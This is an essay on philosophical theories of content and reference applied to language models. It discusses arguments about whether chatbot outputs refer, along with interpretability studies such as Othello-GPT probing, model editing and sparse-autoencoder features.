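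On theories that do not appeal to the past, Swampman has thoughts as soon as he exists. Fodor's conditions concern what would cause a state now, so Swampman can think about dogs if they would make his brain respond as Davidson's did. His states are also linked to one another as Davidson's were, so he has thoughts on a theory of inferential role too. An interpreter who used only present physical facts and behaviour would assign him nearly the same beliefs and desires as Davidson.

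### Boltzmann brains

Swampman appears in a world with trees, but a brain produced by chance might instead float in nearly empty space. The nineteenth-century physicist Ludwig Boltzmann considered the possibility that the order we see around us is an enormous chance fluctuation in a mostly disordered universe. If such a universe lasted long enough, smaller fluctuations would be far more common, and some could produce a single brain with apparent memories of a life that never happened. Such a brain, called a *Boltzmann brain*, might last only a moment.

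The historical theories imply that a Boltzmann brain thinks about nothing. Shea's concession to Swampman does not change this, because the brain falls apart before it can learn anything. The causal constraint likewise implies that it cannot think about trees or brains, since nothing around it has ever regularly affected it. Brueckner reached the same conclusion about a brain in a vat that a computer stimulates at random. Fodor's theory gives no clear answer, because it is hard to say what dogs would cause in a brain that has no eyes and will not survive long enough to acquire them. An interpreter would have no behaviour from which to work out what the brain was thinking.

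Inferential role theories allow the brain to have more content. If the brain lasts long enough for one state to lead to another, it might complete a short piece of logic or arithmetic, which would not require contact with anything outside it. If it forms exactly as my brain is now, it also shares my narrow content. It could think that it has hands only if narrow content is enough for a thought about hands, and the Twin Earth argument suggests that it isn't.

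This seems to offer a quick proof that I am not a Boltzmann brain, like Putnam's proof that we are not brains in a vat, since I am thinking about brains and a Boltzmann brain cannot. The proof has a similar weakness, because a Boltzmann brain could go through the same states as I do when I rehearse it. On a historical theory, the Boltzmann brain's states would have no content, and nothing in them would reveal that they had none.

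## Do the words a language model produces refer?

If a chatbot prints "Peano taught in Bologna", most readers will take the sentence to be about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and anyone who knows that he taught in Turin will call it false. Both reactions assume that "Peano" in the output refers to Peano. Baggio and Murphy point out in *On the referential capacity of language models* that a lot depends on this assumption. If the name refers to nobody, a language model's biography of Peano contains neither truths nor errors until a reader interprets it.

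Theories of content try to explain what a thinker's internal states are about, but a printed word can refer even if the thing displaying it has no such states. The name on a gravestone refers to a person, although the stone has no thoughts about her. But somebody composed the inscription, whereas nobody has composed the sentences a language model produces.

### Words defined by other words

In early AI, programmers wrote the symbols and the rules for manipulating them by hand. Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU (1968) could follow instructions such as "pick up a big red block" in a simulated world of blocks, cones and balls. Its word "block" corresponded to a virtual block because Winograd had programmed it that way. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how a computer's symbols could have a meaning apart from the one that people give them. He called this the *symbol grounding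 problem*.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) recounts Harnad's illustration, in which someone tries to learn Chinese as a first language from nothing but a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every string of characters the learner looks up leads only to other strings, never to anything in the world that they refer to. John Searle's Chinese Room (1980), in which a man follows rules for manipulating characters he cannot read, is similar. But Searle was asking whether any computer could understand, while Harnad was asking whether the symbols in one kind of AI could mean anything.

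Harnad thought the problem could be solved by using neural networks to connect some symbols to sensory input, and then using those symbols to define others. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what "zebra" means from a description. Putnam's causal constraint also allows this kind of indirect reference.

A language model is a neural network, but it learns mostly from text. It represents each token as a list of numbers, called a vector. These vectors are less arbitrary than SHRDLU's symbols, because tokens that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. However, these similarities only relate words to other words. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how such vectors could be about anything outside the text, and they call this the *vector grounding problem*.

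### The octopus

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known sceptical argument about language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagined two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

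The octopus handles small talk well. When A describes a catapult she has built for coconuts, it can send back something encouraging, as B would have done. Then a bear attacks A, and she grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. The octopus has no idea what bears or sticks are, so it cannot help her.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between linguistic form, such as marks or bytes, and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. They conclude that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. In 2021 Bender and her co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots", and the phrase became a slogan for this view.

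The octopus's failure with the bear doesn't show that its words fail to refer. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, so he could not have helped someone find an elm, but his word "elm" still referred to elms. The octopus's failure also depends on how little A and B had written about bears. A model trained on a great deal of writing about bears and improvised weapons could probably give A sensible advice. Mandelkern and Linzen observe in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024) that Bender and Koller's main argument is about what a system could *learn*, and that they did not directly consider whether it could *produce* meaningful language.

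### Borrowing a name

Mandelkern and Linzen use the externalism of Kripke and Putnam to answer the sceptic. In their adaptation of Putnam's story of the ant, you are at a picnic and see ants whose trail happens to spell out "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". At the same time Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, because the proof was Kurt Gödel's. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a language model's sentences are more like the ants' trail or Luke's text.

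Their argument has five steps:

(1) Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano.

(2) Nothing that Luke believes, has experienced or is able to do explains why it refers to Peano.

(3) What explains it is the history of the word, which leads back through his community's use of it to Peano.

(4) The text that a language model trains on contains the word with that same history.

(5) So if the model belongs to the community in the relevant way, its word "Peano" refers to Peano too.

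To support (2), they suppose that Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, the false one. His only substantial belief about Peano is therefore true of Gödel. Luke might try to pick out Peano as the man whose contemporaries called him "Peano", but that description could be false too. Suppose both men went by the name "Georg Kreisel" during their lives and people gave them their present names later. Luke would still be referring to Peano.

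Step (4) is their reply to the objection that a model has access only to form. The form "Peano" does not determine who Peano is, but the word in the training text has a history of people using it to refer to him. The model does not need to know that history to refer to Peano, just as Kripke's man who misremembers where he picked up the name "Cicero" still refers to Cicero.

The paper makes "no claim to a decisive argument" that models' words refer. It claims only to have answered sceptics who infer that the words cannot refer because the model receives only strings of symbols. Step (5) leaves open whether a model belongs to a speech community. The paper treats the fairly ordinary way that models such as ChatGPT converse as preliminary evidence that they do belong to one.

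The final example is Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber, where his only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it and sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Most people would say that he has joined our speech community and is referring to Peano. The example is good evidence that isolation doesn't prevent reference. But Izzy is a human who seems to want to get out, so we can learn little from his case about a system that may not want or intend anything.

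### Water and oxygen

A year later, in *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag argued against step (3). He calls the view that a word's history is enough to fix its reference "naive externalism", and notes that Mandelkern and Linzen do not explicitly endorse it. He objects that this view cannot explain why "water" refers to H2O and not to oxygen.

His argument relies on the theory that when we explain why something happened, we explain why it happened *rather than* something else, by citing a difference between the two. For example, only people with untreated syphilis get the disease paresis, and only about one in ten of them do. If John has paresis and José does not, we can explain this by the fact that John had untreated syphilis and José never did, even though most people with untreated syphilis don't get paresis.

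This kind of history can explain why "water" on Earth refers to H2O rather than XYZ, since people there have used the word around H2O and never around XYZ. But it can't explain why the word refers to H2O rather than oxygen, because oxygen has been present whenever H2O has. Ostertag considers whether deferring to chemists would help, since they do not call pure oxygen "water". However, a chemist who asks for warm water to heat a flask will accept tap water, while one doing a sensitive isotope study means something more exact. To say which of the chemists' uses settle the reference, we would need to appeal to people's beliefs or their ability to tell things apart, which naive externalism was supposed to do without.

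Ostertag's objection to naive externalism is a good one, and purely causal theories of content face similar problems. But people do refer to water with the word "water", so something must make the word refer to water rather than oxygen, whether that is chemists' abilities or the natural boundaries that Lewis appealed to. Once a community has settled what the word refers to, a newcomer, such as a child, can borrow that reference without having to settle it again. Ostertag's objection therefore leaves open whether a language model can borrow a reference that people have already settled.

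Ostertag also objects to the idea that models' words borrow their reference from human speakers. On Kripke's account, a name's reference passes from one speaker to the next only if the next speaker intends to keep it. Ostertag accepts that models' words could in principle refer if models can have such intentions, or if reference does not require them, but he doubts that either is true.

### Does borrowing take an intention?

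Koch offered a stronger defence in 2025, according to Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*. Koch argues that at least names and some related words in a model's text can meet Kripke's conditions for reference, because they inherit their reference from the training data through the same kind of chain that sustains reference among people. However, the chain may not preserve reference if it includes a step at which nobody intends anything.

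Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that the words a language model produces do not refer. They reason that an expression has a literal meaning only if whoever produces it has certain intentions, and that language models lack these intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a small flying mammal, and says "a bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Her statement still seems false, although the circumstances favour the other reading, so her intention must have settled what "bat" meant. A speaker's intention also settles which variety of English she is speaking, and so whether "there is something in the boot" is about a car or footwear. They conclude that intentions are needed for every word, because any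 string of letters could have meant something else.

On their account, these intentions can be implicit, since a child who has never thought about reference can use a name. If Lucy acquires a concept of Peano from a web page, and that concept explains why she later says "Peano", then she has implicitly deferred to the page. Mandelkern and Linzen also allow that borrowing may require some lightweight intention, and they leave open whether models have one. They warn against holding models to a higher standard than children.

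Kripke's example of the aardvark called Napoleon shows that referring with a name takes more than exposure to it. It is also doubtful that a parrot's squawk of "Napoleon" refers to anyone, even though the parrot, unlike the aardvark's owner, has not decided on a new use for the name. So a model's words may fail to refer even though the model makes no such decision either. Borrowing a name probably requires some positive link between the speaker and the name's established use, such as the concept that explains Lucy's words.

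Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for their second premise:

- Tokens often fail to match meaningful units, so the model loses information about which strings are words.
- The model encodes "bat" in the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about.
- The same sort of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in the vectors marks them as language.
- Training only ever rewards the model for predicting tokens.

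The point about "bat" is true of the vector the network starts with, but not of the later ones. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, notes that a model represents "play" in "the children play" differently from "play" in "theatrical play". Mandelkern and Linzen cite a study of BERT, an earlier language model, in which the vectors for different senses of a word formed separate clusters. Such a cluster might play the same role in a model as the concept of a flying mammal plays in Sita's thinking.

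The other reasons are not much stronger. Brains can represent both sound and light, even though nothing in a single nerve impulse marks it as being about one rather than the other. And we can know that training rewards prediction without knowing which internal states the model uses to predict. If some state stands for Peano and causes the model to print his name, the model may meet the standard that Hattiangadi and Schoubye set for Lucy. This argument cannot establish whether models have such states without evidence about their activations.

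Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever propose, without appealing to intentions, that a system can refer to whatever was the dominant source of a body of information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that, on this proposal, a bank's chatbot that tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score might be referring to the boxer Muhammad Ali. This is a problem for the proposal as it stands, but a causal theory could also include the sources of the information used in the conversation. In this case, the credit score came from the customer's own record.

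### If the words only seem to mean something

Hattiangadi and Schoubye must also explain why people learn so much from chatbots. They answer that readers supply an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker produced the text. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly, and the chatbot prints "a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly", she assumes that "bat" means the animal, because this makes the sentence relevant and likely to be true. She gains a true belief, just as she might from a true sentence that ants spelled out by accident.

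Lederman and Mahowald suggest that a model's output gets its meaning from the training text, somewhat as a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* gets its meaning from the original. In their view, a model's words refer even though the model is not a member of our speech communities, because training makes it sensitive to whether text is intelligible. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a photocopier preserves what an author wrote, while a model produces new sentences. They also imagine a language, English\*, with the same grammar as English but very different meanings, and suppose that its texts have the same statistical patterns as English texts. A model trained on English\* would have the same weights and produce the same outputs as one trained on English, so they conclude that models are sensitive to the statistical patterns of text, not its intelligibility.

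Even if this refutes Lederman and Mahowald, it does not show that a model's words fail to refer. Oscar and his twin are also the same on the inside, but their word "water" refers to different liquids because they learned it in different places. An externalist can therefore say that the words of the model trained on English refer to what English speakers refer to, and those of its double to what speakers of English\* refer to.

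### What the words mean and what a speaker means

In a 1977 paper, Kripke distinguished what a word refers to from what a speaker uses it to refer to. In his example, two people see Smith in the distance and take him for Jones. One asks what Jones is doing, and the other says he is raking the leaves. The name "Jones" refers to Jones, but in a sense the speakers are also referring to Smith, the man they can see.

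Mandelkern and Linzen's claim is only about words. A model's word "Peano" could refer to Peano even if the model means nothing by it and has no thoughts about him. A railway station's announcement system can combine recorded words into "the train to Leeds is late" without anyone having intended that particular sentence. The announcement is still about the train to Leeds, and it is false if the train is on time. The engineers did intend the system to use English words with their ordinary meanings, and a chatbot's developers intend the same.

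That may be enough for names and for words like "water", but not for every word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Either woman could have been wearing the glasses, and the glasses could belong to either. A human speaker would normally settle this by meaning one of them. If a model produces these sentences, and neither the rest of the text nor anything inside the model settles it, there may be no fact about who "she" refers to. The output's meaning would then be incomplete, but the names "Sita" and "Maya" wouldn't be meaningless.

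There is a fairly good case that "Peano" in a model's output refers to Peano, since this requires only the right connection to how people use the name, and developers and users may supply part of that connection. The case that the model itself refers to him is much weaker, because the model would need something like an intention.

### Doing without externalism

Baggio and Murphy reject externalism for people as well as for models. They think causal histories can explain reference for at most a narrow class of expressions, mainly names and words like "water". "Democracy" and "love" cannot be traced back to an object or event that somebody could have baptised. "Here" and "now" require a speaker at a particular place and time, and they ask where a language model is. They also doubt that tokens have the right sort of history. For example, a tokeniser that OpenAI used for GPT-4 splits "motionlessness"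 into "motion" and "lessness".

Their deeper objection is that facts about a speaker's mind must determine how her words refer. In their view, two people can communicate because their internal languages overlap, not because their words share causal links to the same objects. Their evidence is an event in which John and James chase each other. We could say that John chased James athletically but not skilfully, and that James chased John skilfully but not athletically. Since no single event could be both skilful and unskilful, they conclude that we are describing our own mental models. But an externalist can say that there were two chases, one by each man, and that each sentence describes one.

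Baggio and Murphy also imagine a model trained only on ants' trails that happened to spell out English sentences. Even if it were as fluent as a model trained on Wikipedia, they think it obvious that nothing philosophical would follow. Mandelkern and Linzen can agree, because an accidental trail has no history of reference. If anything, the example supports their view, since the two models could be alike internally, and only the history of their training text would explain why only one of them produced sentences about Peano.

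Baggio and Murphy say that a model's text can be *about* electrons even though neither the model nor its words refer to them. On this view, people can still check the text for errors. But if the text is about electrons, and is false when it misdescribes them, it is hard to see what more an externalist needs from reference to make such checks possible.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022) that models can mean something without referring. They appeal to *conceptual role*, the way a concept relates to other concepts, which is much the same idea as inferential role. Training on text could teach a model many of these relations. With models, as with people, the proposal works best for logical words such as "and".

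Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an electronic circuit can have the same structure as the inferences people make with "and". An AND-gate outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1, but its 1s and 0s could represent high and low voltage, or bright and dim lights. They are right that the structure gives the meaning of "and" only if what it connects can be true or false, but they rely on their earlier conclusion that a model's sentences are never true or false. Someone who thinks that a model can borrow the reference of its names does not have to accept that conclusion. Still, conceptual role cannot by itself explain how "water" refers, as the Twin Earth case showed.

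### Functions that come from training

Coelho Mollo and Millière try to explain how a model's internal states could refer, which would give its words a link to the world that did not depend entirely on how people use them. They first separate five things that researchers have called "grounding", which Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, and Rhee both set out:

- *Referential* grounding connects a representation with a thing in the world.
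- *Sensorimotor* grounding connects it with sensing or moving.
- *Relational* grounding connects it with other linguistic representations.
- *Communicative* grounding is the adjustment that speakers make to reach a shared understanding.
- *Epistemic* grounding connects it with a store of knowledge.

They argue that only referential grounding addresses the vector grounding problem. Cojocariu agrees with them about this but thinks that the problem remains unsolved.

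Their account of referential grounding is teleosemantic, like Millikan's and Neander's. As Rhee explains, a state is grounded only if it carries information about the world through suitable causal relations and a history of selection has given it the function of carrying that information. Models can receive the information through text, because the world affects what people write. It is harder to show that their states were selected for carrying it, because the main stage of training favours states that help predict the next token, whether or not the text is true.

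Coelho Mollo and Millière emphasise the later training on people's ratings of a model's answers, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. If raters prefer accurate answers, training favours states that help the model get facts right, and those states could acquire the function of carrying information about the facts. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière admit that states in some models can also acquire this function without human feedback, in limited domains.

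Schüle is sceptical because he thinks such training mostly controls a model's output and does not significantly change its internal representations. He points out that earlier GPT models handled meaning in similar ways before developers added this training. His point is not conclusive, because training could give an existing state a new function without changing it much. A more serious problem is that raters reward what *seems* true to them, so a state that predicts their approval could do as well in training as one that tracks the facts. The frog example raised the same problem, since responding to small dark moving things usually got the frog food.

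Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that models understand language or have minds. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* asks what referential grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. One answer is that it would make a model's words refer without readers having to pretend that they do.

### Reference as a profile

Rhee thinks this debate relies too heavily on picturing words as hooked onto objects. Because we cannot inspect another person's thoughts to check that "Paris" is attached to the right city, we look at whether she can tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas, accept corrections, answer the same question in different words and stay on the topic. Rhee calls an organised pattern of such abilities a *referential profile*. These abilities come in degrees, and researchers could test a model for each of them. Rhee's paper proposes how training could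 store such a profile in numbers, but it reports no experiments or scores of its own.

Suppose the text so far is "Paris is the capital of". The network computes a vector *h* that depends on this context, and gives every token *v* in its vocabulary a score

z(v) = h · e(v) + b(v),

where e(v) is a vector that the model has learned for that token and b(v) is a constant. The score is high when *h* and e(v) point in similar directions. The model then turns the scores into probabilities:

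p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), summing over all tokens u.

Training raises the score of the token that actually came next in proportion to 1 minus the probability the model gave it, and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to that token's probability. If "France" came next, and the model gave "France" a probability of 0.7 and "Texas" 0.1, the score of "France" rises in proportion to 0.3 and that of "Texas" falls in proportion to 0.1. So a single example teaches the model a contrast between "France" and every other continuation. After many examples, the weights can distinguish contexts about Paris, France, from contexts about Paris, Texas.

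This shows how a model could store distinctions that people make when they write about Paris. But the same equations would apply to a model trained on the ants' accidental sentences, so they cannot explain why the distinctions are about Paris. Rhee accepts that mathematics does not create reference, and says that reference comes from the people who wrote the text. Profiles also cannot replace the history of a word, because Luke has hardly any profile for Peano, and the little he has fits Gödel better. They are more useful as evidence that a speaker has taken up a word as a name, which the parrot had not done.

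### Images, tools and feedback

In a later blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that models now take in more than text and are more often part of systems that use tools. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe language models as trained on purely textual data, which is therefore out of date for the leading chatbots. Whether this matters depends on what text-only models were thought to lack.

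Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. A model can learn to predict which captions belong with which pictures, so that it gives "cat" a vector close to those of cat photographs. This links one representation to another but doesn't explain what makes either of them about cats. A photograph does have a causal link to a particular cat, so a model trained on photographs meets Putnam's demand for causal contact more directly than one trained only on text. But Luke could refer to Peano without having seen a picture of him. Images mainly help a model tell cats from dogs, and Luke and Putnam both referred to some things that they couldn't tell apart from others.

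Images also make little difference to the argument from intentions, since the network turns them into vectors, as it does text. Someone convinced that vectors cannot amount to an intention about bats will think the same of vectors that came from photographs of bats.

Tools matter more for words like "now". A model that reads a clock before it prints "it is now ten past three" is connected to the time of that particular output, and a model that controls a robot has a better candidate for what "here" refers to. A model that searches the web can also pick up a new name from an article about someone who was unknown when its training ended, as Luke picked up Peano's.

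On a teleosemantic theory, feedback from the world could matter most. When developers train a model to repair software, a computer can run the repaired program and check whether it works. The reward depends on the program rather than on what a rater believes about it. If training favours a state because it carries information about whether a certain file exists, there is a good case that the state is about the file. The model's words about the file can draw on that connection. No such test rewards a model for being right about Peano, so what his name refers to in the model's output still depends on what people have written.

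## Do a language model's internal states represent the world?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that Lucy's word "Peano" refers to Peano, because she has a concept of him that explains why she says it. A language model might meet the same standard if some pattern in its activations stood for Peano and caused it to print his name. Researchers can look for such patterns directly, because they can record every number a network computes and change any of them while it runs, which nobody can do with Lucy's brain. But deciding what a pattern is about takes a theory of content as well as an experiment.

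### Reading activations and changing them

Suppose researchers want to know whether a network distinguishes singular subjects from plural ones. They run thousands of labeled sentences through it and train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict the label from the network's activations. If the probe does well on new sentences, the activations carry information about grammatical number. In Chalmers's terms, probing relies on information rather than use, because it shows what the activations correlate with, not how the network uses them.

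The simplest probes are linear, which means they multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results to get a score for each label. A non-linear probe is a small neural network and can detect more complicated patterns, but it may combine information that the original network never combines. Even a network with random weights passes on some information about its input. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) therefore treats it as far from obvious what a successful probe shows.

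*Interventions* test whether a network uses the information in its activations. Researchers change the activations partway through the computation and see what happens to the output. If they push the activations towards "plural" and the network switches from "is" to "are", it was probably using that information to choose the verb.

With a probe, someone has to decide in advance what to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* avoids this. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite a list of activations x as a far longer list of numbers f₁, f₂, …, nearly all of them zero, and then to rebuild x from that list. Roughly,

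x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …,

where each d is a fixed direction in the space of possible activations and each f measures how strongly that direction is present. Researchers call the directions features. They interpret a feature by looking at which inputs make its number large, which is evidence about information, and at what the model does when they raise the number themselves, which is evidence about use.

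### When does a state count as a representation?

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns these methods into tests for three conditions. A pattern of activations represents a property if:

(1) it carries information about the property;

(2) the system uses that information to perform its task;

(3) it is possible, at least in principle, for the activations to misrepresent the property.

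A successful probe establishes the first condition. Let Z be the property and h the activations. The information they share is I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), where H(Z) measures how uncertain Z is to begin with and H(Z | h) how uncertain it remains once we know h. A probe's average loss L, the usual measure of its error, cannot be lower than H(Z | h). So

I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − L.

If Z has three equally likely values, its entropy H(Z) is about 1.58 bits. If a probe predicts Z with a loss of 0.1 bits, the activations carry at least 1.48 bits of information about Z.

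Researchers test whether a model uses information about a property Z by reducing that information in its activations, leaving other information unchanged, and checking whether performance worsens as expected. If Z is grammatical number, for example, a model completing "the man with the children" might originally give "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If the change makes the two equally likely, the model was using information about number. If the model instead switches to "was" and "were" in the same proportions as before, the change affected something else, probably information about tense.

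Harding illustrates misrepresentation with a hypothetical case in which BERT rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because one of its internal states represents "waltzes" as a verb. If researchers change that state to represent "waltzes" as a noun and BERT becomes more likely to accept the sentence, then the original state misrepresented the word.

These tests are ideals. Nobody can check that an intervention has left every other property unchanged, so the evidence comes in degrees. Harding also stipulates the model's task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a task makes claims about it less general and so less useful for explanation. It also drops the third condition, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. The third condition seems worth keeping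 here, because the possibility of error distinguishes the content *fly* from *fly or pellet*. The stipulated task is a larger limitation. Harding chose it to set aside the grounding problem, so a state can pass all three tests without our knowing whether it is about words or what they refer to.

### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

Othello is a game for two players on a board of 64 squares. A player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of her own, and the trapped discs change colour. Every move must trap at least one disc.

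In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only to predict the next move in a game of Othello from a list of the previous moves. Each of its 60 tokens stood for a square where a player can put a disc (the four centre squares are full from the start). The researchers gave it no board or rules, and nothing to indicate that C4 is next to B4. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on part of a collection of about 140,000 championship games.

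The version trained on random games gave an illegal move as its first choice 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To check that it had not memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This copy had an error rate of 0.02 per cent on games it had never seen.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20 per cent. The best non-linear probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with about a quarter of the time for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The researchers concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

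In the interventions, the researchers picked a square and adjusted the network's activations until the probe classified the square as a different colour. They then compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the network's N most probable moves, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves left out as errors. Scored against the altered board, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the adjustment and 0.12 with it. On 1,000 altered boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

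### Mine and theirs

The claim about linear form did not last. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, took the same network and relabelled the squares. In place of black and white, they trained linear probes to say whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Their comparison gives these accuracies at the best layer:

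| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always guess the commonest state of the square at that point in the game | 61.8% |
| Linear probe for black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear probe for black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe for mine, theirs or empty | 99.6% |

Algebra explains the gap between the two linear probes. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let p be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then m × p. A linear probe can only compute weighted sums of the activations, so it cannot compute this product even if the activations contain both m and p. It can still find the empty squares. About half the squares are empty on average, so a probe that found all of them and guessed the colour of each disc would score about 75 per cent.

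The new labels also made interventions easier. Li and colleagues had needed repeated small adjustments, but Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner by adding a single direction to the activations at each layer. This cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the direction for "empty" removed a disc and left an average of 0.02 errors.

The first study correctly found that the network had a state for each square, but it misidentified how the network coded these states because the researchers had labelled the squares by colour. "Mine" and "theirs" suit the task better than colours because they make the rule for legal moves the same on every turn.

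Later work makes it unlikely that this result was peculiar to one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models on Othello, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report recovering the board layout without labelled examples with up to 99 per cent accuracy, and finding that the models had learned very similar features of the board.

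### A disc, a list or a set of moves?

Let M be the internal state that correlates with the player to move having a disc on E6. M might be about that disc. It might instead be about the list of moves, with the content that these moves leave the player to move with a disc on E6. Or it might be about which moves are now legal.

No probe can choose between the disc and the list, because the list determines the board. In every legal game, the disc belongs to the player to move exactly when the list has the matching property, so

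P(disc is mine | M) = P(list has the matching property | M).

The frog's case was easier in this respect, since flies and small dark moving things do sometimes come apart.

The third reading, about legal moves, is the weakest. M occurs with many different sets of legal moves, and the effect of changing it depends on the discs around E6. If M stood for the legality of a particular move, changing it should affect that move regardless of the other squares. However, the network doesn't always seem to need the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about halfway through a game, the right set of legal moves often appears in an earlier layer than a fully correct board does. They suggest that a simpler method may be enough when few empty squares are left. Changing the network's representation of the board still worked late in the game, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network probably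 uses both methods.

"Empty" is easier to define in terms of the move list than "mine" is. A square is empty just when its name has not yet appeared in the list. Nanda and colleagues found that the direction for "empty" is close to the opposite of what the first layer adds when somebody plays on that square, with an average cosine similarity of −0.862, where −1 would mean exactly opposite. *Not yet played* therefore describes this state at least as well as *empty*. But you can't tell who owns the disc on E6 from any single entry in the list, because the disc can be flipped many times.

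The best evidence that "mine" is about the board comes from the unreachable boards, which no legal list of moves can produce. If the network's states described a list of moves, together they would describe an impossible one. They still describe a possible arrangement of discs, and the network predicts the moves that would be legal on it. The rule that the later layers follow is also easy to state in terms of lines of discs but very hard to state in terms of lists of moves. This counts against the objection that each state describes the list separately and that the intervention has made those descriptions inconsistent.

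Missed turns could also test a cruder reading, on which "mine" tracks only whether moves fall in odd or even places in the list. An Othello player who cannot move misses a turn, but the vocabulary has no token for this, so Black's moves then switch from odd places to even ones. If both the probe's labels and the network's predictions went wrong at that point, the cruder reading would be better supported.

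Even if M is about a board, it is unclear which board. A computer program generated the 20 million random games, and nobody placed any discs, so M in the network trained on those games cannot be about pieces of plastic under the causal constraint. It might be about squares in the program's record of the game, or about an abstract board, if abstract boards are exempt from the constraint as numbers are. In the championship games, people did place discs, and their moves produced the lists used to train the other network. An externalist should therefore allow that similar states in the two networks have different contents.

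The relations among the states would not be enough to identify the square either. Rotating an Othello board 180 degrees swaps E6 and D3 but leaves the starting position and the rules unchanged. The network's 64 states therefore match the rotated board as well as the original, which is a small instance of Newman's objection. M is about E6 rather than D3 because it is linked to the token "E6" and people use that token for that square.

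M's content therefore depends on the theory. Fodor's causal conditions favour the list, since the tokens would produce M even if no board had ever existed. Theories that base content on how the later layers use M favour the board. On Shea's theory, content depends on what explains the network's success in training, and the board explains that success well for "mine" but adds little for "empty".

### Moving the Eiffel Tower

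In larger models, researchers cannot write down the whole world that the text describes, so they usually study one fact or concept at a time. Chalmers describes an experiment that Meng and colleagues published in 2022 on the language model GPT-J. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model outputs "Paris". The researchers disrupted the activations for the words "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer output "Paris". They then restored the original activations a few at a time to see which brought "Paris" back. This method is called *causal tracing*. Apart from the activations just before the output, the most important were in one of the middle layers.

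The researchers then adjusted that layer so that the model produced "Rome". The edited model also gave advice consistent with the change, such as flying to Rome to see the tower. This is better evidence than the single word because it suggests that the edit changed something the model uses for several different answers.

Chalmers notes that causal tracing relies almost entirely on use, with no role for information. He also doubts that the edit reached a robust representation of where the tower is. When the prompt is "Rome has a tower called", the edited model does not answer "The Eiffel Tower". Such edits also seem tied to particular words, so that "cheese" and "fromage" need separate edits. Someone who came to believe that the tower was in Rome could use that belief whether asked about the tower or about Rome, and in either language. The edited state looks more like a wide-ranging disposition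 to continue text about the Eiffel Tower with text about Rome. Even a completely successful edit would show only that changing the layer was enough to change the answers, not that the layer had held the original fact by itself.

### A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest autoencoder had 34 million features, one of which responded to both text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. When they amplified this feature, Claude kept bringing up the bridge.

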